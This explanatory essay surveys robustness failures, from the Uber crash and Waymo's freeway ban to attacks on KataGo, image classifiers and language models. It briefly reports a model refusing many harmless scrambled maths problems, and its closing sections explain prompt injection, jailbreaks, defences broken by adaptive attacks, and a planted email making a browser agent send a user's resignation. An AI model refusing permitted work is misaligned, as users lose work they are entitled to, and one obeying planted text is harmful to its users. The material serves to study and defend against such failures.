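On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. The software labelled her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it did not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, it detected that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency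 action to avoid braking for false alarms, and after that delay the car could not stop in time.

The classifier's wavering over an unfamiliar combination, a person with a bicycle in the dark, resembles the failures on ObjectNet. A program that kept a record of an object's path even when it could not name the object might have braked in time. Uber had also disabled the car maker's emergency braking while Uber's own software was driving.

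The Board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. It listed Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing causes. Relying on a person to catch rare failures had not worked, partly because it is hard to keep paying attention through long stretches without one.

### Waymo's freeway ban and its safety record

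Eight years later Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, carries passengers with no one in the driver's seat. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, barred it from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the DMV did so because three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and because of a separate incident with Highway Patrol vehicles on Highway 280. In the second incident, a driverless car tried to pass a patrol vehicle that was deliberately slowing the traffic behind it (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*).

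The DMV called Waymo's freeway operation "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). This was the second halt of the year, after similar incidents on 18 May led to a restriction and to corrections by Waymo. The DMV noted that the problem had continued despite these measures. The order applies only in California and lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, but Waymo chose to stop freeway rides everywhere else too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas that had freeway rides: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

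By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which did not yet have a fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, November 2026).

In the same weeks, Waymo published its safety record, which Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). According to Waymo's own analysis, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Nothing in the DMV's order contradicts that figure.

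One reason is that a count of injury crashes leaves out incidents that injured no one but could have. Waymo says that the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but the DMV was concerned about the workers who could have been standing in the closure.

The average also hides differences between roads. Suppose that human drivers have the same injury rate on city streets and freeways, that a driverless fleet has 15% of that rate in the city and 75% on freeways, and that 5% of its miles are on freeways. Its overall rate is

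0.95 × 15% + 0.05 × 75% = 18%

of the human rate, or 82% fewer injury crashes. On the freeway the advantage would shrink to 25%, and the headline figure would not show it. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Waymo's real freeway record could be much better or worse. Construction closures are a far smaller share of the miles than freeways are, so a serious weakness there would barely move the average.

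Waymo's cars also tend to make the same mistakes, because they run largely the same software. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next will probably read it correctly, but a layout that misleads one Waymo car is likely to mislead the next, as the three cars in one closure suggest. A successful update corrects every car, but the incidents after May show that the first corrections did not cover all the layouts the cars would meet.

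For the rarest harms, even 270 million miles is a small sample. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would cause about three over that distance. One or two fatal crashes more or fewer would greatly change the comparison. A dangerous fault that occurs on average once every 500 million miles would have a 58% chance of not appearing at all in 270 million.

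## 2019 to 2026: whether more skill and scale bring robustness

In 2019, researchers could still hope that brittleness would disappear as systems got better at their tasks. Image classifiers made mistakes on ordinary photographs too, so their failures under attack may have only reflected limited ability. Go programs allowed a cleaner test because they play far better than any person. With image classifiers, researchers could measure how quickly accuracy under attack rises as networks and training sets grow.

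### Opponents that win by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots that had learned by self-play, in which a program plays many games against versions of itself and adjusts its weights to win more often. In one game, a human-shaped runner must get past a blocker to reach a finish line. The researchers froze the runner's weights and trained a new blocker against it, using less than 3% as many time steps as the runner's training had taken. The blocker could affect the runner's input only by moving its own body, whereas an attacker who edits pixels controls a network's input directly.

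The new blocker fell to the ground in a contorted position instead of standing, and the runner lost to it 86% of the time, compared with 47% against an ordinary blocker. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues fed the runner a fixed, typical position for its opponent in place of the real one. This blinded runner beat the fallen blocker 99% of the time, but lost to the ordinary blocker 78% of the time, up from 47%. So the fallen blocker had won because of what the runner observed, and hardly ever by getting in its way. Unfamiliar behavior alone was not enough to beat the runner, since opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time.

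Retraining the runner protected it against that blocker, but repeating the attack produced a new blocker that beat it. The new blocker won by physically obstructing the runner, which is much closer to how the game is meant to be played, so Gleave and colleagues thought that several rounds of retraining might help. These robots were also well below human ability, so it was unclear whether a much better player would have the same weakness.

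### KataGo and the loop of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and the player who controls more of the board wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and an opponent who fills all of them captures the group.

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores the most promising sequences of moves. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that with 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

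An attacking program learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the weights. A program that starts from random weights loses every game against a strong opponent and learns little from the losses, so the attacker first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

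The first attack exploited a technicality in the scoring rules for computer Go. It led KataGo, playing without search, to pass and end the game while the attacker was ahead under those rules. Wang and colleagues stopped this by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and then trained the attacker again.

This time the attacker learned to lure KataGo into forming a large loop of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the loop and captures it, which decides the game. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

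With no search, KataGo lost all 1,000 games to the attacker. The attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, 82% of 50 games at a million visits, and 72% of 50 games at ten million. Increasing search about 2,400-fold therefore reduced the attacker's win rate by only 25 percentage points. With so few games, the true rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Each move at ten million visits takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer.

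The attacker is otherwise a poor player. Tony Wang, a novice and one of the researchers, beat it by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to the project's page *Human games*. Its training used 14% as much computation as KataGo's, but these losses show that it had not become a better Go player than KataGo.

Another member of the team, Kellin Pelrine, studied the attacker's games and repeated the trick without a computer's help. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* reports that Pelrine ranks one level below the top amateur ranking. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo program then available on a public server. He captured the loop in the other game too, but KataGo had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat KataGo after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a top human player would almost never lose.

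A compute-intensive search had found the strategy, but Pelrine could not have memorised replies to every position. He learned a general plan, which also won him six of nine games against Leela Zero, a separate program. Other players have since used it against several more programs. A commenter on *Go has been un-solved*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the human had only carried out what the search had found, which is a fair point about who deserves the credit.

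### Counting liberties around a loop

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested an explanation in the same discussion. KataGo's network was convolutional, so in each layer every point on the board receives information only from its immediate neighbours. To count the liberties of a long group, the network could pass running totals along the stones. A stone might receive a count of three from the east, add one liberty of its own and pass four to the west.

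This works if the group branches like a tree, because a total that moves outwards never comes back. In a loop, the total can return to its starting point and keep growing. If a loop has six liberties, a total that goes around twice reaches 12, so a group in serious danger looks safe.

Wu found that KataGo's mistake disappeared in many positions when he edited the board to break the loop, even when the attacker's inner group was still surrounded. He estimated that fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games contain a large loop that isn't already safe for other reasons. Simple counting would therefore almost always work, so training would do little to replace it. He was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right.

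### Three attempts to repair it

Go looked like a good game in which to make a system robust. The programs play far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and people can easily explain the trap to a beginner. Playing correctly against an attacker is also just playing Go correctly, so robustness does not conflict with ordinary strength the way it may in image classifiers. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences.

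KataGo's developers had already begun training it to resist the attack. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its training games from positions with loops, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against a May 2023 KataGo network playing at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues had similar success against networks with more than twice as much of this training.

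They also found an attack that doesn't need a loop. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. This would normally be a small loss, because KataGo could capture one stone back. But in these positions, the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks the moves this rule forbids.

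For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo until it could beat the current attacker, then trained the attacker until it could win again, alternating over nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, but it still lost to the attacker from the last round and to a new one that had never played the intermediate versions.

The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points of the board within a single layer. The resulting system played at the level of top professionals when given 32,768 visits. At 512 visits, the original attacker, trained only against KataGo, still won 2.5% of games against it. After further training, the attacker won most games.

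The table shows the attackers' results, all from Tseng and colleagues except the 27%, which comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Defence | Attack | KataGo's or transformer's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on loop positions, December 2023 network | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| The same network | Loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network | Loop | 65,536 | 27% |
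| Practice on loop positions, May 2024 network | Loop, different attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Loop, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Loop, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same | Loop, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Loop | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. The original KataGo lost 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, while the version trained for nine rounds lost only 4% to the new attacker at that setting. But the attacker from the last round, which used about a quarter as much computation as that version's entire training, still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

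All the successful attacks on the second and third defences were variations on the loop, differing in its size and in the shape of the stones inside it. A person who understands the trap handles all the variations equally well, but what KataGo learned about one did not carry over smoothly to the next. More rounds might eventually cover them all, but would require a lot of computation, since finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them.

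The transformer's failure is evidence against the part of David Wu's explanation that blames convolution. The rarity of loops in training could still be the main cause, because a program that plays only itself has little reason to explore positions that neither side knows how to exploit. But a different design may help somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer judges loops better, and Tseng and colleagues describe such a hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable.

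Volunteers have kept training KataGo, and its training site added strong new networks in March and April 2026. Their ratings come from games against other KataGo networks, so a higher rating doesn't show whether the loop still works against them. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues tested is from May 2024.

### Other games

Like KataGo, ByteRL, an agent for the card game Legends of Code and Magic, is a strong player with weaknesses that are easy to exploit. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) repeated an attack on ByteRL in which an attacker trained against the frozen agent. The attacker won about 90% of games once its training had stabilized, with a peak of 97%.

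*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tested how close AlphaZero, the self-play method on which KataGo's training is based, comes to perfect play in Connect Four and Chomp. Both games are small enough for a computer to work out the best moves exactly. The trained players were strong but did not routinely match perfect play. An extra training signal brought them considerably closer, especially in Chomp, so the shortfall is probably due in part to what the players learn from self-play.

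More self-play can also make a program harder to exploit. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), researchers trained opponents to beat an agent that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. The opponents gained about 1.0 unit per round against an early version of the agent, but only about 0.25 against later ones. These opponents used small networks, so a stronger attacker might have gained more. Still, the result shows that skill can bring robustness. KataGo, however, shows that a program can far exceed human skill and keep a weakness that an amateur can exploit.

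### How robust accuracy grows with computation

Unlike Go programs, image classifiers have a single score, robust accuracy, that shows how far they are from full robustness. Researchers can use it to estimate how much more robust scale alone would make them. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness had raised the possibility that networks were too small. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measured how robust accuracy changes as networks grow.

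CIFAR-10's own training set is too small for this, so the researchers used image generators to make up to 100 million new images for each series of experiments. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters by adversarial training, on sets of 5 million to 100 million images. Then they fitted a formula to the results. For generated images as good as real ones, it is

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E.

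N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The loss combines errors on ordinary and attacked images, and A, B, E, α and β are constants estimated from the experiments. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the training set grows, but E doesn't change with either.

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between the size of the network and the number of training images. With good generated images, the two should grow at about the same rate, so when computation quadruples, each should about double. Earlier record-holding networks were too large for their training sets. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% robust accuracy with the same amount of training computation as an earlier one with 267 million parameters, which had reached 70.69%.

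Using these rules and more computation, Bartoldson and colleagues set a robustness record on CIFAR-10. Their network scores 93.68% on unaltered photographs and 73.71% under AutoAttack with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Training it took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

They estimated that more computation would raise robust accuracy only slowly, and that it would level off near 90%. Even with unlimited training images of perfect quality, matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record network needed. That would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years.

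This forecast extends the curve far beyond the experiments that produced it, so the figure of 10³⁰ could easily be wrong by a large factor. It also holds only if methods stay the same. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude from it that progress will have to come from better training algorithms and network designs, which would change the constants in the formula.

### When the attack changes what the picture shows

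A limit near 90% would be strange if every attacked image still showed its original object, so Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their network got wrong under attack. Three people and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures, classified each one.

People also often misclassified the attacked images that the network got wrong. Assuming they would recognise all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. GPT-4 would score 85.31% on the same assumption.

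The researchers called 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly show the labelled object. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers, including GPT-4, gave the right label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. Some invalid images are unrecognisable blurs. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class.

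This contradicts the assumption behind the 8/255 budget that no permitted change alters the correct label. It seemed safe when attacks on ordinary networks produced only faint noise. If such noise doesn't fool a network, the attack has to change features that people also use, and in photographs as small as CIFAR-10's, the budget is sometimes large enough for that. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made to fool robust networks also fooled people more easily.

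An invalid image isn't an adversarial example by the usual definition, so counting it as a failure understates the network's robustness. The table gives the results after Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images.

| | All 10,000 images | The 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Record network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Gap | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

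Both scores rise by about six points, so the gap between networks and people hardly changes. The finding lowers the target from 100% to somewhere above 90%, and a perfect score on this test is probably impossible even for people. But 1,902 of the network's 2,629 failures are on images that still show the right object, so the problem remains unsolved.

The human figures are rough because all three people belonged to the research team and the attack targeted the network rather than them. An attack designed to fool people might lower their score further and narrow the gap. The close match between 90.46% and the predicted limit could also be partly luck, because the images people saw came from attacks on one particular network.

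### The current record and its cost

On the public ranking RobustBench, Mądry and colleagues' network from 2018 has 44.04% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the best network from 2020 has 65.87%, and the best from 2023 has 71.07%. The 73.71% network was still in first place in April 2026, almost two years after its publication. Progress has slowed considerably, even though the later networks trained on tens or hundreds of millions of generated images.

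MeanSparse adds an operation to the record network that removes small variations in its internal signals. It appeared to beat the record, scoring 75.28% under AutoAttack. Testers then calculated the gradient using a smooth approximation of this operation, the same technique that had broken thermometer encoding in 2018. MeanSparse's accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the record network's. Bunzel ranks MeanSparse first because *VanillaBench* uses the AutoAttack score.

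Bunzel mainly studies how much clean accuracy these networks lose. Papers on robustness usually report a network's clean accuracy but not that of a similar network after ordinary training. The table shows averages for the 186 robust networks in four tests. CIFAR-100's photographs are the same size as CIFAR-10's but are divided into a hundred classes. The last column covers only the 90 networks for which Bunzel found a published score for exactly the same design.

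| Test and budget | Robust networks | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 |

The loss is larger on the harder datasets. On ImageNet the table probably understates it, because Bunzel compared the robust networks with ordinary ones trained with an older, weaker recipe. The comparison also can't separate the effects of adversarial training from those of other differences, such as the extra generated images that many robust networks use.

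Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. Take the record network, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, and the best ordinary network, with 99.5% clean accuracy, and assume that the ordinary one fails on every attacked image. If a share q of all images come from an attacker, the two networks make equally many mistakes when

99.5 × (1 − q) = 93.68 × (1 − q) + 73.71 × q,

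which gives a q of about 7%. Below that, the ordinary network makes fewer mistakes overall. A company that sorts holiday photographs would probably choose it. A bank that checks faces might not, because a single successful impostor can cost far more than many rejected customers.

### Measuring the probability of failure

A user who expects no attacker may care less about whether a harmful change exists than about how often one occurs by chance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, call the second quantity probabilistic robustness. For an image x with label y, it is

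PR(x) = probability that f(x + δ) = y,

where δ is a random change within the budget, drawn from a distribution that the tester chooses. Suppose that one in a million permitted changes makes a network misread a photograph. Under the worst-case measure the photograph counts as a failure, just as it would if half of all changes fooled the network. Its probabilistic robustness is 99.9999% in the first case and 50% in the second.

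Zhang and colleagues argue that this is the more practical measure, because many applications only need the risk to stay below an acceptable level. Engineers in other fields commonly accept a small remaining risk. A worst-case score also doesn't improve when failures become rarer, unless they disappear completely.

Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods across 229 networks and seven datasets to test whether training on random changes is the best way to resist them. In most cases, adversarial training protected better against both random changes and attacks than methods designed for random changes, with little or no extra training time. The specialised methods kept more clean accuracy, and their performance carried over better from training images to new ones. A method that searches for the largest regions of failure around each image combined several of these advantages, but training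 took longer.

Probabilistic robustness has two weaknesses as a measure. Its value depends on the distribution of changes, and evenly spread noise on every pixel is a poor model of fog, a dirty lens or a new camera. A network could have excellent probabilistic robustness against such noise and still fail in a Thai clinic. Small risks also take many tests to measure. To be 95% confident that the risk for a single photograph is below one in 10,000, a tester needs to try about 30,000 random changes without a failure, though more efficient estimators exist.

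It also cannot replace the worst-case measure when someone is trying to cause a failure, because an attacker does not choose at random. Dangerous loops are so rare in ordinary Go that KataGo was very unlikely to lose to one by accident, but Pelrine produced one in each of his 15 games.

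## 2023 to 2026: language models facing reworded and hostile text

Researchers can limit how much each pixel of a photograph changes, for example to 8/255 of its range, because changes that small don't alter what the photograph shows. Text has no comparable measure, since one new word can reverse the meaning of a sentence and a complete rewrite can preserve it. Researchers therefore test language models with changes that should leave the right answer the same, such as new names, typing errors, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences.

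By 2023, researchers had shown that adding an irrelevant sentence to an arithmetic problem could make a language model get it wrong. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues recount in *Brittlebench* (2026) that people commonly responded to such findings by assuming larger models would not have the problem. This has turned out to be partly true for harmless changes, but not for text written to mislead a model.

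### School arithmetic with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a public collection of school maths problems that need only basic arithmetic. A model might score well on it because its training data included some of the test problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) checked for this by turning 100 of the problems into templates that keep the story and solution steps but leave the names and numbers blank. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-problem test, then ran 25 models on them.

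Scores varied between versions of the problems. The gap between the best and worst scores was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini, both small models. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was towards the high end of the scores on the new versions, which could mean that the originals had leaked into the training data.

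The spread alone is weak evidence of brittleness. Luck alone would produce a gap of about 18 points between the best and worst of 50 such tests for a model with an 80% chance of solving each problem. The high scores on the original problems are stronger evidence, although GPT-4o's average hardly dropped. All the models also took the same 100 originals, so slightly easier numbers in those problems would have raised every model's score.

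Mirzadeh and colleagues found a much larger effect when they added a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested, significantly for o1-preview and by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause often did not help.

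Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. On this account, subtracting the small kiwis is a shortcut, because nearly every number in a school problem is meant to be used. But children learn the same convention, and some might subtract the kiwis too. The researchers did not test people, so the result shows that the models relied on the convention, but not that they relied on it more than a pupil would.

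### Irrelevant sentences since then

In 2025 researchers looked for sentences that would distract reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. According to heise's *Cats irritate reasoning models*, they used a cheap model to find the sentences and then added them to problems for stronger models, including DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. A remark that cats spend most of their lives asleep doubled the chance of a wrong answer to simple maths problems. Three additions together, one of which suggested a wrong number, made errors more than four times as likely. A doubled error rate can still mean a small drop in accuracy, for example from 98% to 96%. The sentences transferred from one model to another, much as adversarial images do.

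Training models on problems that contain irrelevant text helps them cope with it. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues built artificial maths problems in which they controlled how much irrelevant text appeared. Models trained with strong distractions did better on problems like those in training and on unfamiliar ones.

Later models do well on the original test. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) started from the same 100 school problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues had used. Only GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model compared, failed badly when the problems included irrelevant sentences. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also handled most changes in wording and format.

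The results are worse on harder problems. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, wrote 60 graduate economics problems, kept them private, and added a passage to each, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. Across 38 models, the added text lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from 58.7% to about 46%. Thirty-seven of the models did worse and the other hardly changed. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy with and without the passage but did not shrink the drop. The wrong answers usually came with a coherent derivation, so a reader could not spot them by checking whether the conclusion followed from the working.

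Akimitsu also concluded that reasoning offers no protection. That depends on how one measures the damage:

| Type of model | Accuracy without the passage | With the passage | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| No reasoning mode | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

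The groups' losses in points are too similar to tell apart statistically. But a model can only lose answers it would otherwise get right, and models that reason by default lost about half as large a share of those answers as models with no reasoning mode did. This suggests that reasoning gives some protection but doesn't prove it, because the group with no reasoning mode has only five models and the groups also differ in other ways.

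### Typing errors and paraphrases

Romanou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, changed the wording of six multiple-choice tests in ways that should not affect the answers. The table shows the points lost under the most harmful version of each kind of change, averaged over the six tests.

| Change | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 32B | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and altered spacing | 9.42 | 7.54 | 6.49 | 9.32 |
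| Extra characters before and after the question | 21.61 | 5.41 | 1.87 | 0.77 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 14.78 | 0.83 | 1.56 | 4.75 |
| Paraphrases | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 5.66 |

Stray characters around the question lowered the small Llama model's score by more than 20 points but affected stronger models much less. Typing errors lowered all four models' scores by roughly similar amounts. The two commercial models date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with little time to reason, so the newest models may do better.

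More reasoning does not necessarily help with typing errors. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), errors like those people make on a keyboard lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy on four tests by about 9 points in standard mode and 14.7 points in thinking mode. But each test had only 100 questions, and on one of them standard mode scored three points higher after letters were swapped, presumably by chance. The gap between the two modes could also be partly due to chance.

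Average accuracy can also hide how often individual answers change. Suppose that a model answers ten questions, each worded in five ways, and gets 80% right. It might get the same eight questions right in every wording, or it might get every question right in four of its five wordings. A user of the second model can never tell which wording will fail. Romanou and colleagues separate the two cases by splitting the variation in the results:

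total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

In the first case all the variance is between questions, and in the second it is all within them. Changes of wording accounted for up to half of the total variance in the models tested. Each test was run only once, so some of that half may be randomness in the models' output. Even a single kind of change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases, which makes small differences on a leaderboard hard to trust.

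Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, removed randomness from the answers of 13 models by making them always choose their most likely output. Paraphrasing the questions usually lowered average accuracy by no more than about five points. But for some combinations of model and test, the answer to the original question differed from the most common answer to its paraphrases more than 23% of the time. Most of the models were old or small, and GPT-4.1 was among the strongest.

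Some of the drop in scores may come from faulty paraphrases. People who checked a sample agreed that 92% to 98% of the paraphrases, depending on the test, kept the exact meaning of the original question. A few paraphrases with altered meanings would lower the scores of strong and weak models alike by a few points. On GSM8K, all 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points, although their original scores ranged from 62.7% to 94.9%. Faulty paraphrases would also have little effect on a model's most common answer across all the paraphrases of a question. When scored on that answer, GPT-4.1 got 93.6%, close to its original 94.0%. Faghih and colleagues found that a model can recover part of the loss by rewording a question itself several times and combining the answers.

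Much stranger changes do little harm to some of the best models. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, took problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, and scrambled the text in 13 ways. They reversed words, wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid or interleaved two problems, and always told the model how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely withstood the changes, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused to work on many of the scrambled problems. Among models with downloadable weights, accuracy fell by up to 54%, and some failed completely on particular changes. Part of that loss may reflect the limit on answer length, since unscrambling the text uses up space and the researchers counted unfinished answers as wrong.

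### When the added text is false

Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on longer tasks. They divided 620 science and maths problems into tasks of 3 to 13 steps, in which later steps use earlier results. They made one change to each task and compared the outcome with an unchanged run.

Replacing scientific terms with equivalents, or changing the units, lowered the eight models' scores by an average of 3 to 4 points when the change came early in a task and 10 to 11 points when it came late. A false premise lowered scores more. GPT-5.6, the most accurate model on the unchanged tasks, fell 31.1 points, from 96.4% to about 65%, while Claude Opus 5 fell 16.9 points, from 89.1% to about 72%. Changes to the reasoning, such as a statement that contradicted an earlier result, lowered scores by an average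 of 51 points.

The models usually carried on as if nothing were wrong. Altered data lowered the success rate by 34 to 53 points but hardly slowed progress through the steps. Errors that spread beyond the step where they first appeared persisted to the end 83% of the time. These scores need careful interpretation because Lyu and colleagues always marked answers against the original problem. If a number has changed and nothing else in the task contradicts it, a careful person would also use the wrong number. The result is clearer for false premises and contradictions, which a model can check against its background knowledge or earlier results.

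### Instructions and data in one stream

An attacker can make an assistant misbehave by exploiting the same tendency to go along with whatever text it receives. The model receives a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which contains both the developer's instructions and the web page or email it has to read.

An ordinary program can store an email as data and never execute any of it. A language model has no such barrier between data and instructions, because the same layers process every token. Software around the model can mark where the email begins and ends, and developers can train the model to prioritize the user's words over the email's. But the markers are also tokens, and the priority is a learned tendency that may fail on unfamiliar text.

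A rule to ignore every instruction in an email or web page would not work well either, because people want an assistant to go through a list of tasks from their manager or follow installation steps. The model has to identify which instructions the user would want it to follow, and an attacker can write text that makes it choose wrongly.

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants hostile text for the model to read, and the victim is usually the user. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, trying to get answers that the developer trained the model to refuse. Prompt injection matters more as models gain the ability to act, since an assistant that can send mail or delete files can do more damage than one that can only write a summary.

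### Twelve defences tested again

Developers have proposed many defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 of them in *The Attacker Moves Second*. In the original evaluations, almost no attacks had succeeded against most of these defences. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they broke through most of them more than 90% of the time.

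The simplest defences rely on wording. One marks the text that the model should trust, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the request prominent. As few as 1% of attacks from a fixed, known set succeeded, but more than 95% of adapted attacks succeeded against both defences. Other defences train the model on examples of attacks. As with adversarial training for images, this works best against attacks that resemble the examples.

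The earlier tests had mostly reused attacks written for other models, the same mistake that Tramèr and colleagues had found in defences for image classifiers five years before. Nasr and colleagues argue that testing had become worse than it was for images a decade earlier. A simple program that follows the gradient finds better attacks on images than any person could, but automated methods for text are slow and unreliable, and skilled people often do better. Nasr and colleagues organised a competition with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario they were given, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

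The attackers had plenty of time and computing power because the tests were meant to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. A defence that fails such a test could still stop careless attackers. The failure rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to determine which defence is best.

### A risk to reduce

In December 2025 OpenAI said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*. Nolan (2025) also reported the admission in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*. Atlas, OpenAI's browser, has an agent that can view pages, click and type for the user. In one OpenAI demonstration, a planted email caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of drafting an out-of-office reply.

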